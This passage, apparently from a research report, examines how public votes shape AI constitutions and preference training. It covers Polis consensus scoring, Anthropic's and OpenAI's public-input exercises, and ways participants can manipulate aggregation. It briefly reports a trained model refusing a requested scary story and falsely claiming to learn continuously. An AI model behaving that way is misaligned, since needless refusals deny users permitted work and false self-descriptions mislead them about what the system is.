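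Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements nobody could understand, and rewrote others so they could stay. They also removed requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

Moderators can remove a small group's concerns before votes are counted, and this project removed about three-quarters of what people submitted. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations, Gelauff (2026) found that organisers typically reject much less. They rejected a median of 14% of participants' statements in conversations where people voted on nearly everything available to them, and 30% in more open-ended ones. The rejected statements had drawn less agreement than others in the same conversation, mostly because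 more people passed on them, not because more disagreed. That suggests moderators tend to remove what is unclear or off topic, though a statement about an unfamiliar problem may also get many passes.

### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis doesn't ask participants which group they belong to. It works this out from their votes, as Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain:

1. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. "Agree" is +1, "disagree" is −1 and "pass" is 0. It drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.
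2. It fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.
3. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which the rows differ most, turns each row into a point on a flat map. People who voted alike end up close together. Because the filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the middle, the software pushes them back out, multiplying their position by √(number of statements / number they voted on).
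4. A clustering method called k-means divides the points into groups, each gathered round its own centre. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly.

In a 2015 consultation about Uber in Taiwan, this produced one group for the company and one against it. Both groups supported fair regulation and compulsory insurance. They disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners, but not about whether the taxi service could improve, so the wording of a statement can determine whether groups agree on it.

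The map is based on little data. In the Anthropic exercise, the average participant voted on fewer than one in seven of the 275 statements, so most of the table was filled in with averages. Grossi (2026) writes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that principal component analysis was not designed for agree-or-disagree data and that k-means is not obviously the right way to group people for this purpose. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, accepts on its *Opinion Group* page that there is no single right way to detect the groups.

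Gelauff found that three-quarters of the conversations ended with two groups. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, he got the same number in only 70 of 112 conversations. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive and starts each update from the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order of the votes. The software also always looks for between two and five groups. A distinctive 3% of participants will therefore probably end up inside a much larger group, where their votes make little difference.

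### Group-aware consensus

For each statement s and opinion group g, Polis estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees:

P(g, s) = (1 + number in g who agreed) / (2 + number in g who voted).

The added 1 and 2 give a statement without votes a starting value of one half. Their effect fades as votes come in. Passes count as votes, so they lower the estimate just as disagreement does. The group-aware consensus score multiplies the estimates:

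score(s) = product over all groups g of P(g, s).

Suppose A and B in the running example are the two opinion groups. People vote on a principle that would make the model give answer X, a second that would make it give answer Y, and a milder third that 60% of each group can accept. The table adds two more statements. Everyone in A wants the first, but few people in B do. The second matters a great deal to B, while most people in A pass on it. The overall figures use the population shares of 60% and 40%, and the table leaves out the small effect of the added 1 and 2.

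| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Support overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For X | 65% | 20% | 47% | 0.13 |
| For Y | 35% | 80% | 53% | 0.28 |
| Milder statement | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| A's favourite | 100% | 20% | 68% | 0.20 |
| B's special concern | 30% | 100% | 58% | 0.30 |

Group A's favourite has the most support overall but comes fourth when scored by the formula. The scores would be the same whether A supplied 80% of the voters or 8%, because the formula uses only the rate of agreement within each group. A developer who uses the formula doesn't have to correct the balance between opinion groups, provided that the software finds the right groups.

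Each group also gains something close to a veto. With 20% support in B, a statement can't score more than 0.20, however popular it is in A. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the method is deliberately designed so that one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group unanimously supports it. Very few votes can be enough for this near-veto. If only three members of B have voted on a statement and all three disagreed, B's estimate falls to 0.2.

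A veto lets a group block principles but not add any. B's special concern has unanimous support in B and a majority overall, but it still ranks below the milder statement. The votes don't show that B cares deeply about its special concern and only tolerates the other statement. A principle on the issue that separates the groups scores lowest. If Polis formed its groups from opinions about X and Y alone, one group would contain X's supporters and the other Y's, and both statements would score close to zero.

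### Products, minimums and the way the groups are drawn

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Structure of Bridging* that, for a given number of supporters, the product of two groups' support rates is highest when half the supporters come from each group. The smaller group's support rate must then be much higher. Take 100 voters, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and a statement that 60 of them support. If support is 60% in each group, the score is 0.36. If 30 supporters come from each group, the rates are 43% and 100%, and the score rises to 0.43. In the running example with 600 people in A and 400 in B, one more supporter in B raises X's score about five times as much as one more in A, a ratio that nobody chose as a target weight.

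Remesh, another platform for group discussion, scores a statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. Under this rule, the even split scores higher, at 0.60 against 0.43. The rule applies the maximin idea from earlier in the report to principles instead of answers. Remesh usually works with groups that the organisers name in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, so it can protect a group that a clustering method would miss.

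Splitting a group into identical parts leaves the minimum unchanged, as with maximin training, but it can change which statement has the higher product. Suppose 90% of A and 50% of B support one statement, while 55% of A and 80% of B support another. The products are 0.45 and 0.44, so the first ranks higher. If the software splits B into two groups with the same opinions, the products become 0.23 and 0.35, and the second ranks higher. The minimums stay at 0.50 and 0.55.

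Blair and colleagues object to both platforms for relying on a single division of the participants. Their alternative treats every statement as a possible way to divide them. One version takes each pair of a statement's supporters, finds the share of the other statements on which the two disagree, and adds up these shares to score the statement. A statement therefore scores well if its supporters agree on little else. In tests with missing votes, the rankings from their methods were much more stable than those from Polis. But a small minority can no longer veto a statement. If the minority makes up 2% of a statement's supporters, its members appear in only about 4% of the pairs, so the statement would keep nearly all its score without them.

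### From votes to 75 principles

To choose which public statements to include, Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the highest-scoring statements until these also contained 95 distinct ideas. Matching the number of ideas made the two documents comparable and reduced the risk that training would fail. The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723, which just under half of the 275 statements met.

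This is a demanding standard, because with two groups, a statement supported equally in both needs about 85% agreement in each. All five statements in the table above would fail. If more than 28% of either group disagreed or passed, the statement would be excluded even if the other group supported it unanimously. If one group had made up 5% of the participants, about 1.4% of all participants could have blocked a principle that everyone else wanted. With five groups, the same cut-off would have required 94% agreement in each. The amount of dissent needed to exclude a principle therefore depended on the length of a company document and the number of clusters, neither of which has anything to do with fairness.

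Participants mostly agreed with one another about how a chatbot should behave, and the median statement scored 0.70. Some statements failed for lack of general support, including demands that AI should have emotions and that developers should not train it on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Two others failed because the groups disagreed about them. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

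Leaving both sides of a dispute out of the constitution doesn't make the model neutral about it. When the model is asked about liberty and welfare, its answers will still depend on its original training text, its other principles and the human comparisons that taught it to be helpful, which were the same for both of the team's models. A group that blocks a principle in the public vote may therefore leave the decision to a pool of raters in which it is badly under-represented.

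The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. Three statements about disabled people became a single principle, to choose the response that is most understanding of them and most accessible to them. Three people merged the statements independently and settled their differences by discussion. Participants had voted on the original statements, not the merged versions.

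Constitutional AI draws principles from the list during training, so a theme that fills many entries comes up more often. The team merged duplicates partly to keep a popular theme from gaining weight just because many people had typed it in. Even so, at least ten of the final 75 principles concern honesty or accuracy, and only one mentions disabled people. Huang and colleagues considered drawing principles in proportion to their consensus scores but decided against it. They acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others, and that they left the model to handle conflicts between principles.

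### How the trained model differed

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 public principles beside the company's 58 and estimates that about half of the ideas overlap. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often describes what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The team trained one model on each document and kept everything else the same. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on general knowledge and school mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The accessibility principle may explain that larger improvement. It also shows that a principle about a small group can pass a consensus test, as long as people outside the group agree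 with it instead of abstaining.

Human raters found the models about equally helpful but slightly preferred the company's version on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. On political questions, the public model's answers matched the opinions of every American political group two to three percentage points less well than the company model's did. The researchers think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. Both models remained closest to liberal views, so asking a representative sample for principles did not change that balance.

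Some broadly popular principles had odd effects. One was to choose the response that is "least scary", and when the researchers requested a very scary story about death, the public model refused while the other model wrote one. Another was to prefer responses that show signs of learning from mistakes, and the public model falsely claimed that it learned continuously. These are single examples from prompts chosen to reveal differences, but they show why it is risky to rely on agreement about abstract wording. Few people who approve of "not scary" are thinking of readers who enjoy horror stories. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour before they vote. They had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. For privacy reasons, they also didn't compare votes by demographic group, so nobody knows whether a particular minority was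 unhappy with the result.

### OpenAI's collective alignment work

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from concrete answers instead. The study covered about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

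The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns and tested whether a new rule would bring its ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher-led approach picked up subtler points. In one conversation, the researcher saw that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the automated approach missed this.

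This design gives minorities less formal protection than group-aware consensus does. The project focused on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. An average of 80% can also hide a dissatisfied group. If a fifth of the participants agreed with the Model Spec 60% of the time and everyone else agreed 85% of the time, the average would still be 80%.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up released in January 2026, keeps more of the disagreement. Participants rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. Unlike Polis votes, these ratings show how strongly people feel. If 80% of raters give a criterion +2 and the other 20% give it −10, its average is −0.4, so the minority's strong opposition outweighs the majority's mild support. The drawback is that participants can gain influence by exaggerating.

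The dataset's full version contains about 15 criteria per prompt, including some that contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants. In tests on new answers, the full version matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs and the core version on 76%. The majority also dominates the combined ranking, so discarding a minority's criteria would hardly change the score, even if those criteria mattered.

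Even in the full version, a criterion's weight depends on how many people rated it, because its score is the average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters. When a participant wrote in a criterion, only that participant rated it, so it counts half as much as a criterion with the same average rating from 16 people. This puts concerns that the researchers didn't think of at a disadvantage.

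### Letting an AI draft the common statement

Selecting from what people submit can miss a compromise that nobody wrote down. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, was designed to write one. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024), members of a group wrote down their opinions, and the system used them to draft statements for the whole group. The members criticised the drafts and the system revised them. Across 5,734 participants, people preferred these statements to ones by human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

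A summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, reports that the AI's statements presented the majority position better than those of human mediators, but that the two didn't differ significantly in how well they included the minority position. A fall in disagreement could mean that both sides moved or that the minority gave way. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models can over-represent majority views and neglect minority ones, which is a risk when they are used to summarise opinions.

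Generative social choice, a related idea, aims for proportional representation instead of a single common text. A language model writes candidate statements, and a voting rule picks a small set in which every sizeable group can recognise its own view. To choose five statements for 1,000 people, the method looks for the statement that would best satisfy a group of 200, sets those 200 people aside, and repeats the search among the rest. In the running example, 470 people prefer X and 530 prefer Y. Each side gets two statements, and the fifth has to suit the remaining 70 supporters of X and 130 supporters of Y.

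No group has a veto under this method, and a view held by a fifth of the participants is guaranteed a place among the five statements. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a summary based on social choice left people feeling better represented than the one from Polis. But statements that represent public opinion well may not work as a constitution, because if some favour X and others favour Y, the model receives contradictory instructions. If training draws the statements at random and three of the five favour Y, the reward model would learn a small preference for Y. Strong optimisation would then make the model favour Y almost every time, just as it does with raw comparisons. The method is better suited to a model that sets out several views in one answer.

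### Constitutions for small communities

A group too small to influence a national constitution could write its own. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, members of a community propose and vote on principles in Polis, and group-aware consensus determines which ones are included. The model needs no retraining. For each question, it consults the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it.

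One of the communities was the Second Life Project, for people returning to society after long prison sentences. Its members wanted the AI to understand the after-effects of imprisonment and to suggest contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. Standard advice can put them at risk, because what they tell a therapist employed by the parole department may reach their parole agent. In a national vote, most people would probably pass on such a principle, and those passes would keep it out of the constitution. Sri Lankan journalists and Nigerian social media influencers also wrote constitutions, which emphasized local law, languages and customs.

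All three communities finished the process, but many members then made little use of the models. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people can already tell a personal chatbot what they want, so collective rules are more useful where individuals lack that control, as with an AI tutor for a whole school district or a system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. A local minority there faces the same problem on a smaller scale, and the selection rule matters as much as it does nationally.

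### How far developers' own constitutions rest on public input

The developers kept the final decision in both large exercises. Anthropic trained the public model for research, while its Claude products at the time used the constitution the company had written. OpenAI reviewed its proposals internally, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had reasons that participants could not have weighed, such as the risk that a permissive rule might allow large-scale political manipulation. It didn't ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

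Public input is still advisory in the 2026 work. Hitzig and colleagues present their dataset as a way to study disagreement and state that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists public feedback as one of several influences, including experience with deployed models and new capabilities, and says the company is investing in mechanisms like collective alignment. OpenAI also says that the higher a rule ranks in its hierarchy of instructions, the less likely the company is to adopt a change to it.

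## Participants who try to steer the result

The calculations so far mostly assume that people answer honestly, describe themselves accurately and take part only once. Some people won't, particularly when a vote shapes a model that millions use. Strategic participation means joining, abstaining or misreporting to move the result towards what one wants. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever everyone else does.

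A lone rater in a pool of 1,000 has little reason to try to steer the result, because one person's answers barely affect it. Organised groups and people who can answer under many identities are a bigger concern. Research on the subject is mostly about what participants could gain, and there is much less evidence about how often they try.

### Misstated preferences

When raters choose between only two answers and the weights are fixed, they always do best by voting honestly. With three or more answers, raters can sometimes gain by lying under Borda scoring. In the 23-voter example from the first section, R won with 25 points, ahead of Q with 24 and P with 20. Nine voters rank Q first, R second and P last. If two of them move R to last place, R drops to 23, P rises to 22 and Q wins. If five of them do it, P rises to 25 and wins, even though it is their least preferred answer. The lie therefore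 needs some coordination to work. Standard reward-model training still creates the incentive to lie, because it ranks answers by their Borda scores.

Objectives designed to protect people can also reward lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes each answer by its features and each rater by how much they value each feature. In one of its examples, the features could be humour and detail. Rater 1 values only humour, and Rater 2 values both. The first answer has some of each, while the second has more humour and no detail. Under MaxMin-RLHF, Rater 1 gains by pretending to dislike detail as much as they like humour.

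| | Rater 1's reported score | Rater 2's reported score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, both honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Second answer, both honest | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| First answer, Rater 1 lies | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second answer, Rater 1 lies | 0.75 | 0.375 | **0.375** |

The lie makes the first answer look terrible for Rater 1, so the method switches to the second answer. Rater 1's true score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Rater 2's falls to 0.375.

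Groups can do the same in the running example. When each group's less popular answer scores zero, maximin training produces X 69% of the time. If 40 of B's 160 Y supporters choose X instead, B appears to gain less from each Y answer, so the model has to produce Y more often to bring B's score up to A's. By choosing X, these 40 people reduce its share of the model's answers to 40%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single rater can ruin the result for everyone else under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates each rater's utilities and looks for the policy with the highest total, allowing for estimation error. Suppose 999 raters each gain about one point from the first answer and nothing from the second, while the last rater gains nothing from the first and 0.01 points from the second. The last rater claims to care enormously about a feature that only the second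 answer has, although nobody actually cares about it. If the method lets one person report a preference as strong as those of the other 999 combined, the second answer wins, and the total benefit falls from about 999 points to 0.01.

This worst case depends on adding up reported strengths without limiting anyone's share of the total. Ordinary pooled training is probably less vulnerable to this kind of lie, because each rater supplies only a small share of the comparisons.

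### What a strategyproof rule can cost

A developer might respond by accepting only strategyproof rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any such rule can produce as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit, however much data the developer collects.

The proof treats training as an election in which each possible answer is an option. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, states that a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance must either always follow the same voter or choose from at most two options. Allan Gibbard extended this result to show that strategyproof rules that do use chance must be lotteries over rules of these kinds.

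Suppose each of 1,000 raters has a different favourite answer, worth one point to that rater and almost nothing to anyone else. They all share a second choice, worth 0.99 points to each. Choosing it would produce 990 points in total, while following any single rater would produce about one. A rule limited to two options will almost always miss the shared second choice if that choice could be any of a large number of answers. Every strategyproof rule therefore scores close to one point in some election of this kind, about a thousandth of the possible total.

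Real populations rarely combine a lack of shared favourites with a compromise that suits everyone almost perfectly. But developers often want compromises from public input, and the theorem shows that a strategyproof rule can't be relied on to find them.

### Letting a random rater decide

Some strategyproof rules are nevertheless simple and may work well enough in practice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's work as a series of choices between two answers. Under a random dictatorship, a lottery picks one rater for each question and the model gives the answer that rater prefers. Lying can't help, because a rater's report matters only when the lottery picks that rater. The developer could also hold a separate vote on each question, counting only which answer each person prefers, so nobody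 gains by exaggerating how strongly they prefer it.

The lottery can give some raters a higher chance than others. With the group weights from the running example, X would appear 47% of the time. Raters would still have no reason to misreport their preferences, as long as the developer sets the weights before seeing any reports. One trained model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, or come as close to it as the developer wants, so the developer doesn't need to store a separate model for each rater.

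Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule as raters' choices become free of error. This assumes that a fixed set of features captures people's preferences, that the training questions match those the model will be asked, and that the model chooses answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Developers who use the harder optimisation described in the first section can't rely on this finding, because the last assumption fails.

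Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. It does worst when a small group with a very strong preference faces an overwhelming majority with a weak one, and there is no limit to how much total benefit it can lose. The loss was limited in four real datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving-car dilemmas and the answers in Community Alignment. Even so, some of the 2,387 Community Alignment raters in the study ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

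To prevent that, the developer can set a minimum benefit for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Those weights depend on what people report, so, as in maximin training, someone could get more weight by exaggerating an injury.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that limits the gain from lying without ignoring everyone but one rater. It works in four steps:

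1. Estimate how much each rater values each feature, using only that rater's comparisons.
2. Calculate a margin of error around each rater's estimates.
3. For each feature, take the median across raters, and find the range of medians that the margins of error allow.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

A median is hard to manipulate. If a rater values humour at 2 and the median is 1, reporting 200 leaves the median at 1. Reporting a value below 1 could lower the median, but that would move it further from the rater's own value. With perfect estimates, the method is exactly strategyproof.

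With real data, estimation errors leave some room for manipulation. If each rater judges n comparisons and there are d features, a rater's gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n) times a factor that measures how well the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies. With ten features and 40 comparisons per rater, √(d/n) is 0.5, so the bound offers little protection.

The method also relies on the strong assumptions that utilities are sums over known features and that the developer can raise or lower each feature independently. The second assumption doesn't always hold, for example when more detail makes an answer longer.

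The guarantee on the quality of the result is weaker still. For k raters, the shortfall from the best average result is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and the coverage of the data. With 1,000 raters and ten features, each rater would need about a billion comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1. The method may do better than this bound suggests, but the paper contains no experiments that would show it.

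Using the median can also harm a minority with strong feelings. Suppose 60% of raters value a feature at +1 and 40% value it at −3. The average is −0.6, so the model should avoid the feature, but the median is +1. The proof treats the median as close to the average when there are many raters, which is reasonable if opinions are spread symmetrically but not here.

### Limiting what a group can gain

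A developer can settle for a weaker protection, which allows some lies to pay but limits how far a group can exceed its size. Kim and colleagues prove such a limit for their proportional policy, which gives each answer a frequency based on its worst result in any pairwise vote. If a share w of raters truly rank an answer first, and its worst pairwise result is u, they can't raise its frequency above

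u / (u + 1 − w) ≤ (1 + w) / 2.

Everyone else still ranks some other answer first, so the other answers' worst pairwise results must add up to at least 1 − w. The group's answer can therefore have at most the frequency on the left.

If the nine of the 23 voters who rank Q first are honest, the model produces Q 38% of the time. They can't raise this above 44% by misreporting their preferences, and moving R to last place gains them nothing. Under ordinary training with hard optimisation, two of them could switch the model from almost always producing R to almost always producing Q.

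The simpler limit on the right is loose for small groups and would allow 2% of raters to raise their answer to 51%. The tighter limit caps it at 9% if the answer's worst pairwise result is 10%, so the protection for everyone else depends on how unpopular the answer is outside the group.

Kim and colleagues measured these gains with the film rankings described earlier. They let one group of raters at a time misreport and averaged the resulting increase in how often the model recommended that group's favourite film. Nash learning, the second method in the table, looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in pairwise votes.

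| Training method | Average gain in frequency |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0.061 |
| Nash learning | 0.012 |
| Proportional policy, κ = 1 | 0.0009 |

The setting κ controls how strongly the policy favours leading answers. The advantage over both other methods lasted up to a κ of about 10. An average can hide a large gain for one group. Under standard training, participants are most tempted to misreport their preferences when two answers are nearly tied, because a few false reports can then reverse the outcome.

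Developers can also search for lies that would benefit a participant. An and Du describe how designers of learned auctions look for the false bid that would benefit a bidder most, then train the auction to reduce that gain. A weak search underestimates the gain, so an auction that looks safe in training can fail against a better-chosen bid. A developer who tests a preference-training rule this way should treat a search that finds no beneficial lie as weak evidence of safety.

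### Claiming to belong to another group

Rules that make honest votes the best votes don't stop people from lying about who they are. Suppose 27 of A's 520 X supporters in the running example claim to belong to B, whose members get more weight. The pool now appears to contain 773 people from A, 493 of whom prefer X, and 227 from B, 67 of whom prefer X. Weighted support for X becomes

0.60 × (493/773) + 0.40 × (67/227) = 50.1%.

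X wins again because 2.7% of the raters gave a false answer to one background question. With β at 0.1, X's frequency rises from 23% to 51%. If 60 raters lied, it would be about 75%.

A quota panel has the same problem. Suppose the panel has 300 seats for A and 200 for B. If 27 people from A falsely claim to belong to B, a person who claims B has an 88% chance of a seat, compared with 39% for one who claims A. The quotas look correctly filled, but on average 24 of B's seats go to people from A, and expected support for X is again 50.1%.

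Lying about group membership has the most effect when the group has the fewest raters. If B supplied only 20 of the 1,000 raters, three false claims would be enough for X to win. Capping the weights would reduce the effect of each false claim, but with the cap of 5 discussed earlier, X would win even if nobody lied.

Developers can reduce the incentive to misreport by recording participants' backgrounds before participants know which groups are scarce. They can still publish the groups and target shares after enrolment closes and before counting any votes. Checking answers against earlier platform records also helps, but a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because people describe their ethnicity differently at different times and some records are wrong. Strict checks could also exclude people who can't document their membership of a group or have good reason to keep it private.

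### Selection lotteries that reward lying less

With quotas on many attributes, the choice of lottery affects how much a volunteer can gain by lying about their own. Under LEXIMIN, a well-chosen lie can guarantee a seat because nothing limits the highest selection chances. Flanigan and co-authors responded in 2024 with Minimax, which keeps the highest chance as low as possible but does not stop the lowest chances from being very low. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* tested Minimax on nine real panels, and in eight of them some volunteers had almost no chance of selection.

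The same paper proposes Goldilocks, a lottery that controls both extremes by minimising

(highest chance / average chance) + (average chance / lowest chance).

Suppose c of the n volunteers coordinate lies about their traits, knowing exactly how the algorithm works and who else has volunteered. If every combination of traits in the pool is common enough, Goldilocks limits the increase in any liar's chance of selection to something proportional to (√c)/n. Under LEXIMIN, the increase can be proportional to c/n. If 5% of volunteers lie, inviting more people shrinks the limit under Goldilocks but not the possible gain under LEXIMIN.

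Goldilocks did better in practice than this theory guarantees. In eight of the nine panels, its highest selection chance was no more than 10% above the lowest possible value. Its lowest chance was always at least 70% of the best possible value. In the panel where LEXIMIN did worst, LEXIMIN's highest chance was 3.5 times the lowest possible value, compared with 1.4 times for Goldilocks. But in four panels, the quotas alone made somebody's selection certain, so no lottery could have removed the reward for having that person's traits.

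de Azevedo and Gölz prove that MaxEntropy, which makes every valid panel equally likely, also has the best possible resistance to false claims as the number of volunteers grows. Its panels are hard to predict, which makes it harder for outsiders to know whom to bribe or pressure.

None of these lotteries would solve the problem in the running example, because with a single attribute and exact quotas, the number of seats and volunteers in each group determines its members' average chance of selection. Recruiting more volunteers does reduce the temptation to lie. With 8,000 from A and 2,000 from B competing for the same 500 seats, a false claim raises someone's chance from 3.75% to about 10%, instead of from 37.5% to nearly 100%. A larger pool also dilutes a campaign with a fixed number of members, but if the same percentage of A's volunteers lie, the panel is as distorted as before.

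### Mobilised and fake participants

A campaign can also change the result without anyone lying. Suppose 100 more people from B volunteer, all of them real members who prefer X. B now has 300 volunteers, of whom 140 prefer X. A quota still limits B to 200 seats, but about 93 of them go to X supporters instead of 40. Support for X on the panel rises to almost 58%, even though A and B still have exactly the right shares of seats. A quota caps a group's total influence, but neither a quota nor reweighting stops a faction from increasing its share of that influence.

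The table shows how many people it would take to give X a weighted majority, depending on how many of the original 1,000 raters come from B.

| Change to the pool | 200 raters from B | 20 raters from B |
|---|---|---|
| X supporters in A claim to belong to B | 27 | 3 |
| More X supporters from B join | 21 | 3 |
| More X supporters from A join | 134 | 164 |

The under-represented group is the easiest to steer, and giving its members more weight also gives more weight to anyone who infiltrates it. Recruiting more real members is the best protection, because each newcomer then has less effect on the group's result.

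Fake participants make it easier to steer the result, since one person can invent many members of whichever group has the highest weight. Dividing each account's influence by its number of judgments doesn't help, because it makes additional accounts more valuable. Language models can now complete an online survey fluently and keep an invented life story consistent, so passing a test designed to catch careless people is poor evidence that a participant is real.

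Consistency tests can even favour a campaign, because organised participants and automated accounts can be very consistent, while honest people who are unsure may fail. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the choice of cut-off can greatly affect the result. Developers should compare results with and without the filter, and check participants' identities separately.

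Inviting people at random is safer than letting anyone join. If a campaign has 1,000 members in a population of ten million and the organisers send 20,000 random invitations, only about two members will receive one. Drawing names from a reliable register also makes it harder to create fake participants. But the campaign could still win an unusually large share of the seats if its members accept far more often than others do. People missing from the register also have no chance of taking part.

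Methods that infer groups from votes have a different weakness. Participants don't report their group, so they can't lie about it, but they can join an opinion group by voting as its members do. Suppose a Polis group has 50 members, and 60% of them support a moderate statement, as do 60% of the other, larger group. If 25 people join the smaller group and vote against the statement, support there drops to 40%, and the group-aware consensus score drops from 0.36 to 0.24. The same 25 people would have much less effect in a group of 950.

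Inferred groups are particularly risky with maximin training, because a group that makes up 1% of the population can force an even split between X and Y, as in the earlier example. Ten fake accounts in a pool of 1,000 could do this if the method treated them as a separate group. A minimum group size would make this harder but would also remove protection from real groups below that size.

### Near-copies of answers and statements

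People can also change the result by adding close copies of an option. Suppose the 23 voters see P, Q, R and a close copy of Q, and half prefer Q to the copy while half prefer the copy. Their opinions of P, Q and R stay the same. An option scores a point each time a voter prefers it to another option.

| Option | Score before | Score with a copy of Q |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 32 |
| Q | 24 | 35.5 |
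| R | 25 | 35 |

Q now wins because its copy gives it another opponent it beats half the time, while R loses to both versions of Q. Copying an option doesn't always help it, since adding a copy of R would also make Q win, by 37 to 36.5.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-copies of an answer can skew standard reward-model training. These near-copies often arise by accident, because a language model tends to write the same answer in slightly different words. Participants can also create them deliberately if they are allowed to contribute prompts or answers.

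Their remedy gives each answer a weight that reflects how different it is from the others. They represent answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer, so near-copies divide a weight that one answer would otherwise have had. The reward model's loss becomes

− Σ w(y) w(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

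where w is an answer's weight, P(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z, and λ limits the size of the scores. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a sufficiently close copy changes the scores very little, provided that people also value similar answers similarly. In the voting example, giving Q and its copy half a weight each makes R win again.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, with simulated raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies of descriptions changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art under standard training, but barely moved the average scores under the weighted loss. The test used one prompt, and they caution that it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

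Halpern and colleagues point out that the protection depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two texts that express the same view could be measured as dissimilar and so count separately. The measure could also hurt a minority if it treats an answer that differs from the majority's by one important word as a copy. The weights can also give a lot of influence to an odd answer simply because nothing else resembles it.

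Exact copies of an answer don't affect Nash learning without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Halpern and colleagues note that even extremely close copies can change its result. The proportional policy is more exposed because it gives each version of Q its own share, so adding the copy raises Q's combined frequency from 38% to 55%. Kim and colleagues' limit on manipulation covers false rankings but not additional answers, so a developer who uses the policy should merge duplicates first.

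Copies also matter when people vote on principles. Five versions of a popular statement can all pass group-aware consensus, and adding four copies of one principle to a list of 75 raises its chance of being drawn at random from 1.3% to 6.3%. Many statements about one dispute can also make Polis more likely to divide participants by their views on that dispute, because each statement adds a column to the table of votes. Moderators can merge duplicates, but this lets them decide which differences in wording matter.

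### How each method responds

The table compares the main methods. It leaves out manipulation by organisers, who can steer a result by choosing which raters judge which items.

| Method | Misstated preferences | False group membership | Mobilised or fake participants | Near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted pooled training | Some lies pay when there are three or more answers | No effect | Influence grows with numbers | Can change the winner |
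| Quota panel | Depends on the training rule | Raises the chance of a seat | Cannot exceed a group's seats, but can fill them | No protection |
| Reweighting by group | Depends on the training rule | Raises the liar's weight | Cannot exceed a group's weight, but can change how it votes | No protection |
| Maximin over groups | Lies can pay | Can change what a group appears to want | Can take over a small group or form a new one | No protection |
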